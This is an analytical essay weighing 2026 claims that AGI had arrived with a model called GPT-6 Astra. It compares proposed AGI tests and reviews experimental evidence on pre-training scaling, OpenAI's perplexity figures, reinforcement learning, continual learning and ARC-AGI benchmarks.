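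On 6 September 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he mentioned OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called the town "the birthplace of AGI".

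The number of chips used for Astra doesn't show what it can do. Huang also gave no definition of AGI this time, so the first two steps of the argument are missing. His post, which dates AGI's arrival to September, is hard to reconcile with his statement in March that it was already here. He may have had a more demanding definition in mind by September, but he didn't say so.

Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In a passage that Forrester quoted, he called the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The first complaint is correct. The second is about motive, and Huang has a financial one. The Next Web reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and Nvidia has yet to book the sales of the 400,000 further chips he promised. That is a reason to give his word little weight, but it doesn't make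 the claim false.

### What Brockman said and what OpenAI declared

Brockman's view changed over 2026, and his earlier remarks come close to defining AGI. In the spring he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he was "70 to 80% there". R&D World reports that he expected AGI within a couple of years, and expected it to be jagged but with a "floor" high enough that the AI could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him in the same interview as saying of text models that "it is going to go to AGI". He was claiming that text models would be enough to reach AGI, which is consistent with his estimate that OpenAI wasn't there yet.

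At the Astra briefing on 3 September, Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He was more tentative in remarks reported elsewhere. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he predicts that people will look back on this as about the time AGI was created, and adds, "I think it might be about this model". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) repeats a Washington Post quotation in which he lets readers decide whether Astra qualifies.

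Brockman's main new evidence was computer use, in which a model reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. Such a model can in principle use any program a person can. Until recently, an AI system could work with a program only if someone had written a connector, software linking the two, and many programs had none. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called computer use "almost this universal connector". Fortune (2026) reports that he had been thinking about the idea since 2015 and regarded it as a possible start of the AGI era. He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but he now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

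If D is the high floor he described in the spring, people can test whether a model reaches it, and Astra does not clearly do so. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* cites OpenAI's own figures, which give Astra 72.6% on one test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows. Test designers choose hard tasks, so these scores don't mean that Astra fails at a quarter or more of ordinary office work. But a model that can open any program can't necessarily do almost any task in it.

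In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, Brockman suggested another standard when he said that with the previous model, Astra or the next one, "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about people's opinions, so a survey would test it better than any benchmark. The interviewer, who thinks AGI should be able to learn continuously, asked whether writing things down was enough. Brockman cares whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, and regards the method as a detail. He said that models keeping notes in a "scratchpad" had gone much further than anyone would have reasonably expected. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the scratchpad a workaround.

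OpenAI itself did not declare AGI. Business Standard found no formal claim of it in the launch materials, and The Next Web found that the company's official account didn't use the term. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the model's strengths and benchmark results. At the briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman, who had already called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", said it no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). He then closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

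Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI saw no downside in using it. Brockman chose a line that would make headlines and avoided a formal statement, which would have invited questions about criteria. Other senior people at OpenAI spoke differently. Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

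On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay urging extreme caution. Somebody could consistently hold both views, although The Next Web treats the essay and the post as opposite descriptions of the same model. Pachocki's concern was that no laboratory understands alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and anyone who believed AGI had arrived would have more reason to share it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* quotes a remark that is closer to a disagreement, in which Pachocki wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour". That counts against AGI only under definitions that require a human kind of mind, and most definitions in use do not require one.

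### Astra and the tests researchers have proposed

Neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang named a test, so the AGI Society compared Astra with tests others had proposed. The society acknowledges at the start of its comparison, published on 10 September, that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

The list covers some 75 years of proposals, the oldest of which is the Turing test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. For both tests, the AGI Society had only results from earlier GPT models. Other proposals require a body or a long time. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The Robot Student Test requires it to take a university degree, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires it to do the jobs people are paid for. The comparison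 also includes research on general-purpose robots and the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars.

Astra's results cover reasoning, computer use, software, science and professional work, and the AGI Society accepts them as evidence on several proposed components of general intelligence. Nobody had directly tested Astra on other components, so the claim remains unproven, but Astra has not failed those tests either. Astra would fail the Coffee Test because it has no hands, but that matters only under definitions that require a body.

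The best-known benchmark in the debate was ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, which differ because of the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence wasn't there yet. One of Marcus's main objections, which he made in an October 2025 lecture quoted by R&D World, is that language models go wrong on things unlike their training data, a problem he had written about in 1998. Astra's results in environments it had never seen are evidence against a strong version of that claim, although these environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most workplaces.

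The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only formalised and checked the proof. The internal model's work therefore can't support the claim that Astra is AGI, though someone relying on the plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter could count both models' work.

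Marcus prefers a test he devised with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They drew up ten tasks in December 2024 for a bet about where AI would be at the end of 2027, and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Some of the tasks are things many people can do, such as following a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Others are things trained professionals can do, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases. The remaining three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human help.

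A system must do eight of the ten tasks to pass. Three of the ten are prize-level, so it has to do at least one of those, which hardly anyone alive could do. The test works well for settling a bet because a system that passed would impress nearly everyone, but a system could match an ordinary professional at every task on the list and still fail.

Ben Goertzel has tried Astra. He told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do on his own, though it does it faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is an odd argument against AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be generally intelligent by most definitions. He presumably meant that he could have done all the tasks he gave it, but we can infer little from that about how many of his abilities it has. The lack of creativity is a better objection, but we would need to know what Astra would have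 to produce to count as creative.

### Musk's claim of superintelligence

According to El Cronista, Elon Musk wrote on X on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed readers to the singularity, a supposed point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technology. He was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis by the commentator Liv Boeree, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Musk didn't define superintelligence or say which system had reached it.

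Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't do what an untrained eight-year-old can.

Whether this refutes Musk depends on what he meant by superintelligence. A system can be both superhuman and narrow, which is how Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold. If Musk meant that an AI had surpassed people at mathematics, the state of driverless cars is irrelevant. If he meant that it had surpassed them at everything, either of the two tasks LeCun gave that it can't do is enough to prove him wrong.

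The 20 hours are the more interesting part of the reply because they concern how fast people learn. As with Chollet's ratio, one can object that evolution and childhood should count as training. LeCun could answer that people need very little new practice because they have that background, and that nobody has yet given a machine an equally useful one. Experiments can help settle this disagreement about how learning works.

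### Which disagreements are about words

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Without the word "AGI", Agüera y Arcas and his critics could agree on a list of what GPT-4 could and couldn't do. But Brockman and someone who doubts that Astra can do almost any task on a computer would still expect different results if they gave it a thousand such tasks.

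| Claim | What the system must do | A main reply | Does the dispute survive without the word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Attempt an open-ended range of tasks | The models reasoned poorly | Hardly, as both sides accept this |
| Grady and Sonya Huang, January 2026 | Figure things out | Agents fail at longer tasks | Hardly, as they concede it |
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Show broad competence, without perfection | Models don't learn lastingly | Partly, over whether notes can replace learning |
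| Jensen Huang, March 2026 | Build a billion-dollar business, if only briefly | One success could be luck | Yes |
| Jensen Huang, September 2026 | Not stated | He gave no definition or evidence | Nobody can tell |
| Brockman, September 2026 | Probably, do almost any intellectual task on a computer | Astra still fails many such tasks | Yes |
| Musk, November 2026 (superintelligence) | Not stated | Cars can't yet drive themselves everywhere | Only if he meant all abilities |

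Verbal disputes can still matter. If a law or a company's safety policy applied to "AGI", its effects would depend on the definition, and some definitions would serve its purpose better than others. A government worried about unemployment should care whether a system can do whole jobs, and would learn little from hearing that language models have been general since 2023. But the government has to choose a definition for that purpose, because further tests of Astra can't show which one is correct.

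### Who has moved the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Musser recalls that after machines beat people at chess and Go, researchers redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart, and he says the laboratories have lately been trying to erase it. Forrester, which thinks AGI has arrived in a barely competent form, accuses Marcus of this. Marcus had helped develop the definition published by Hendrycks and colleagues, but when Huang made his claim in September, Marcus pointed to the ten tasks, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence.

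The ten tasks are older than the definition, which came out in October 2025, so he didn't invent a harder test after seeing Astra. But he did choose the harder of two tests he had helped to write, and he didn't say how Astra would do on the other. The ten tasks also leave out the task set in an unfamiliar kitchen, which was one of his earlier five, so in that respect he had made the test easier for a machine without a body.

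Proponents have lowered the standard for AGI. Jensen Huang lowered the test from an AI starting, growing and running a company to an AI creating an app that soon disappears. Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an audience in April that the company had a formal definition of AGI. In September he announced an AGI era without applying it, although OpenAI had not changed the definition in its charter. TechRepublic and The Next Web reported that he offered his personal view and left the verdict to others.

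Changing a test is sometimes reasonable. People once thought that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess at the highest level, but Deep Blue did so without it. Chess had been a stand-in for broad intelligence, so they were right to look for a better test. The same reasoning can justify lowering a standard. A test that requires above-average ability in every faculty is too strict a measure of human-level intelligence, because most people would fail it.

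A critic who raises the standard for AGI after each success, without explaining what the last test failed to measure, can never be proved wrong. The same is true of a company that announces AGI without stating a standard. Marcus and Brundage, by contrast, wrote down their tasks, pass mark and deadline in advance. Jensen Huang's 2023 prediction also has a deadline, 2028, but he would still have to say which tests count.

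## What training experiments show about current methods

If known methods are enough to reach AGI, developers should be able to keep improving models by applying more computation and better techniques to existing training stages. Researchers can test this separately for each stage, although most published experiments use models far smaller than those frontier laboratories sell.

### Pre-training and the price of each step

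A common rule of thumb is that a model's ability rises with the logarithm of the computation its developers spend on pre-training:

S = a + b log₁₀ C

Test scores can be modelled as S = a + b log₁₀ C, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, S is a score on some broad test, and a and b are constants that fit past models. Suppose a model that took 10²⁵ operations scores 50, and b is 10. Then 10²⁶ operations give a score of 60, and 10²⁷ give 70. The first ten-point gain takes 9 × 10²⁵ extra operations, and the second takes ten times as many. Someone who complains of diminishing returns and someone who sees steady progress may therefore be describing the same line, because the first is measuring the gain per dollar and the second is measuring the gain per tenfold increase in operations.

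Researchers have better evidence for a related law about loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts how Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation, across several orders of magnitude. They advised developers to spend extra computation mainly on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same pace, so developers could get more from the same computation without any new kind of training. One can write the law as

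L = E + k C^(−α)

where E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable, and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks. With an α of 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 11% of the avoidable loss.

Nobody knows E, so long forecasts are unreliable. The table compares two invented laws that agree on the first two models. One has no floor and an α of 0.05, and the other has a floor of 0.5 and an α of about 0.107.

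| Operations | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.50 | 0.61 |

A laboratory that had trained models with up to 10²⁶ operations could easily mistake the difference between 0.79 and 0.81 for measurement error. By 10³⁰ operations, the two laws' predictions differ widely. An experiment can therefore confirm that a trend has held so far, but it can't rule out that it will flatten at a scale nobody has tried.

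In late 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead, and many people believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many users, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training computation than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two other explanations for the decrease. Companies had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance, mainly through reasoning, and they were short of chips. Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025, and that a pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

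The chip shortage explains a pause, but also limits how long the old pace can continue. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would need to multiply its computing capacity by ten each year, which You considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require nearly fivefold growth each year, which he thinks might be feasible.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

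The best public evidence on whether pre-training still improves is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of several of the company's models. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so lower is better. If Pachocki uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of L means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L).

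| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful chains of thought |
| The model behind OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but he expects them to be transformative |

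These small differences multiply over a long text. A model at 0.76 typically gives the correct next hundred tokens about ten billion (e²³) times as much probability as a model at 0.99 does.

The measurements come from a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph changes little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then falls steeply starting with GPT-5.3. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, and that pre-training then started to improve again.

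The flat part of the graph may be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it released GPT-4o in 2024, and it is unclear whether Pachocki corrected for this. If each new token held 5% more text, an equally good model would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so a flat line could hide progress. The change came too early to explain the fall in 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he adds that OpenAI admits there was little test data.

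Microsoft has since reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with the same tokenizer, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's result depends on a peculiarity of one training run. But Microsoft's contract has given it access to OpenAI's research methods, so the replication isn't fully independent.

OpenAI's figures are strong evidence against the view that pre-training had stopped working by 2025. They are weaker evidence that scale alone revived it, because OpenAI did not publish how much computation each model used, so outsiders can't place the models on a scaling curve. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The graph would look the same whether that research consisted of better data and more efficient versions of existing designs, which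 would support McGrew's claim, or included a fundamentally new idea, which would show the claim to be wrong.

Pachocki links falling perplexity to new abilities, but he acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz points out that the models were improving in many ways at once, so the jump in mathematics may have had other causes. Perplexity also captures almost none of the benefit of reasoning, because a chain of thought greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

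### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Pachocki describes pre-training as the source of a model's intelligence, and reinforcement learning as one way of drawing it out. To test this, researchers compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning with the base model it started from, and give both many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p each time,

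pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt. Over 64 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If training raises its success rate to 90%, the model has become far more reliable at something it could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested them on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, mostly using Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights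 solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

For example, training could raise a base model's chance of solving one problem from 5% to 90% while lowering its chance of solving another from 5% to zero.

| | Average success on one attempt | Average success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern within a single training run. The model's success rate on one attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its success rate within 256 attempts fell steadily.

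A model might reach the right number by luck despite bad reasoning, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest primary-school word problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one chain of thought was correct. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests.

Later experiments mostly agree about short training runs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small Qwen model solved 29 word problems after reinforcement learning that it had gotten wrong before. The base model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the gain from short training was in formatting, though longer training also modestly improved the model's reasoning.

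Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a model's text reinforcement learning needs to change. They had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME competition problems and substituted the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. The base model's success rate on one attempt rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, against 19.3% for the trained model. So the base model could nearly match the trained model if a few important choices were made for it. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which suggests that training had also removed some useful variety.

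These results don't refute the sufficiency claim, since McGrew's list includes pre-training as well as reasoning. But if Yue and colleagues are right, pre-training is the main limit on what reasoning can achieve, so the claim depends heavily on pre-training continuing to improve. A chess experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports this. Models learned from human games before reinforcement learning, and more pre-training consistently helped when they had many attempts.

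Greater reliability can also matter as much as a new ability. A programmer can run 64 candidate programs and keep the one that passes the tests. A doctor has no such test for 64 candidate diagnoses, so a model that is right 5% of the time is useless to her, but one that is right 90% of the time may be useful.

### Longer runs, harder problems and tools

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their result. Many of the experiments that found no new abilities ran for only a few hundred training steps. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Their longest run lasted about 2,000 steps, judging by a later comparison.

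In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems usually raised a Qwen model's success rate on one attempt at mathematics but lowered its success rate within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task, training raised both rates, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. The success rate within 1,024 attempts tended to rise where it had been low before training.

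Even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that the model learned a new way to solve problems. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and training raises this to once in 1,000. Its chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts rises from 1% to 64%, even though the base model could already solve it occasionally. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that reinforcement learning can widen or narrow coverage just by changing how often a model uses each of its existing strategies.

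They also looked directly for new strategies. On average, the base model used 3.24 different approaches to a question and the trained model used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. These approaches may not be new, because an approach the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 attempts. The researchers would need many more samples to tell a new approach from a rare one.

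Reinforcement learning works especially poorly on problems that a model almost never solves. In the most common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all the attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts will all fail more than 98% of the time.

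*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by having a teacher give the model a little help on problems just beyond its reach. Once some attempts succeed, reinforcement learning can make the new approach more common. This method improved the model's chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model could gain new abilities from distillation, or training on a stronger model's worked solutions. Both methods need a teacher with knowledge the student lacks, and a laboratory training the world's best model may not have one.

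Tools may also give models new abilities, because a model can learn from what it finds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small Qwen model to answer questions with a search program. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching, the base model answered 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model answered 81. Both models solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems without tools.

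Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend what agents are able to do. Their evidence is thin, since the trained model gained five questions and lost one. If training had no effect and each of these six questions was equally likely to be gained or lost, a result at least this good would occur about 11% of the time. They also found that training mostly made the model favour strategies it already had, and improved how it used the information it gathered. Cheng and colleagues describe the same change in less optimistic terms.

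By late 2026, nobody had clearly shown whether reinforcement learning can give language models fundamentally new ways of reasoning. The frontier laboratories could settle the question with their largest training runs, but they rarely publish the comparisons with base models that outsiders would need.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Laboratories can also ask how much more performance they will get if they simply pay for more reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on this question. They found that success on mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve:

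R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model reaches 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times as much computation and 99% at a hundred times, so the second tenfold increase adds very little.

Khatri and colleagues used the curve to predict a run's results up to 100,000 processor-hours from its first 50,000, and the predictions were good. But that is only a doubling, and they tested the model on the same kind of problems it had trained on. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of similar curves depended on the mix of training problems and on what they tested.

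In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the software that generated the model's attempts and the software that trained it rounded numbers slightly differently. Using higher precision in the network's final layer raised the estimated performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models also had higher ceilings. A plateau may therefore reflect a poor training recipe that engineers can fix without any new concept, so it doesn't necessarily count against the sufficiency claim. The experiments don't show how many such improvements remain.

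The amount of computation used for reinforcement learning will also start to matter more. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much computation on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pre-training. From that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about a third to the total computation used for training. A second tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to nearly four times the computation used for pre-training. OpenAI had already made one such increase by April 2025, when it used more than ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. Some of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 may have come from early increases in reinforcement learning that added little to total computation and can't be repeated.

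### What the combined gains show

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. GPT-4 scored about 126, o1 about 142, GPT-5 150 and Astra 167.

Reasoning training is the natural explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI released o1-preview five months after the estimated change in trend in April 2024, but that estimate could easily be off by a few months because new models arrive at irregular intervals. OpenAI's perplexity figures strengthen the case for reasoning. If its pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, most of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 must have come from elsewhere, and reasoning is the largest known change.

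It is harder to explain why the index's growth didn't speed up again in 2026. The index rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, or about 16 points a year, even though OpenAI's pre-training was improving much faster than before. Perhaps gains from reasoning were slowing as gains from pre-training grew. Or the index may understate improvements that benchmarks don't test. Outsiders can't tell without knowing how much each training stage contributed to Astra.

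OpenAI's launch page for Astra describes the model as the result of years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and doesn't announce a new kind of training. The gains over GPT-5.6 Sol were uneven. By OpenAI's figures, the score on one test of scientific computing rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, while the score on a software-engineering test rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%. Still, Astra is good evidence that the known methods were producing substantial improvements in 2026, though a company might not mention an important new technique on its launch page.

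At 15 points a year, the Epoch index would pass 210 by late 2029, but nothing in its construction links any score to AGI. A system could keep gaining points for better mathematics and programming without acquiring a lasting memory. Pachocki's forecast has the same problem, since he predicts transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

### Learning after training has ended

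Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning is the main obstacle to AI replacing workers. People are useful, he wrote, largely because they build up knowledge of their job, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play the piece. However good the notes become, no student will play well, because some skills come only with practice.

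If he is right, a model could beat every professional on a written test and still be a poor employee after six months. Anyone who defines AGI by the jobs it can do would then have to wait for continual learning before saying it has been reached, however well scaling works. Defenders of current methods reply that a model can use a long context window, written notes or frequent retraining in place of continual learning.

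Models have become considerably better at handling long contexts. OpenAI tests this by hiding eight similar items in a long text and asking the model to find a particular one. On texts of between about half a million and a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and Astra 96.3%. But the trained model that Zhang and colleagues studied wrote about 6,500 tokens for each competition problem, so it would fill a million-token window after about 150 problems. Finding earlier text is also easier than learning from it to do a task better.

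Notes can also help a model keep track of work that no longer fits in its context window. When a session with OpenAI's coding tool Codex grew too long, earlier models replaced the history with a summary, and each new summary could lose details, such as why an attempted fix had failed. Astra can keep separate notes and search the earlier conversation for anything it didn't write down. Astra's two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores also suggest that how a harness manages context can matter a great deal.

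Patel's saxophone example is about what notes can't convey, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much that might be. The trained model began its answers with "Alright". Making the base model start with the same word recovered 35% of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Another 56% depended on later choices, which simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" could not reproduce. A few words can thus replace a surprising amount of training, but in this case they couldn't replace most of it. Detailed notes might do better than one word, especially with a stronger model.

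Retraining changes a model's weights, so it could in principle teach what notes can't, but it risks catastrophic forgetting. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. When Gemma learned by imitating written solutions, it got worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. Qwen lost less, probably because the solutions came from a larger Qwen model and were closer to what it would have written. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting but did not prevent it. On many tasks outside mathematics, training on the same problems raised one model's scores and lowered the other's.

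Their explanation is that imitation strengthens only the strategies in the examples, while reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that works and so preserves more of the model's earlier abilities. Zhai and colleagues saw a similar difference on questions that needed two searches. Their model lost the ability to answer seven questions after imitation, but only one after reinforcement learning on the same training questions.

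Each of these experiments involved a single round of training, whereas an employee learns every day. If each daily update erased 1% of a model's older abilities, 37% would remain after 100 days. Reinforcement learning might keep the losses well below that, but it needs a score for every attempt, and much of what people learn at work comes without one. For example, a new employee can remember that a client hates phone calls after a colleague mentions it once.

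Researchers could test Patel's argument more directly by putting an agent in one job for six months, with its notes and any retraining its developers chose. They could then compare it with a fresh copy of the same model, to see whether experience had improved its work, and with a person who had started on the same day.

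## What benchmark tests show

A six-month trial like that would be slow and expensive, so most public evidence about what AI systems can learn comes from benchmarks that take minutes or hours. ARC-AGI is especially relevant because Chollet designed it to test how well a system learns new tasks. The dispute over Astra was mostly about the newest version, ARC-AGI-3.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

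Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input grid into its output, then apply it to a new input. Models receive the grids as numbers, one for each colour. An invented puzzle, cut down to a single row, might look like this:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 5 0 0 | 2 5 5 2 |
| Example 2 | 7 1 0 0 | 7 1 1 7 |
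| Test | 4 8 0 0 | ? |

The right half mirrors the left, so the answer is 4 8 8 4. Real puzzles have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but they need little more outside knowledge than this one. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a model can't look up the answer, and each puzzle gives too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle.

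ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its rules have several steps. For example, the solver might have to mirror the row and then recolour it using a key elsewhere in the grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a solver can hardly guess the outcome without working through every step. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average.

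The foundation reports that models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in pre-training. Reasoning models did much better, which fits McGrew's decision to list reasoning as a separate fundamental.

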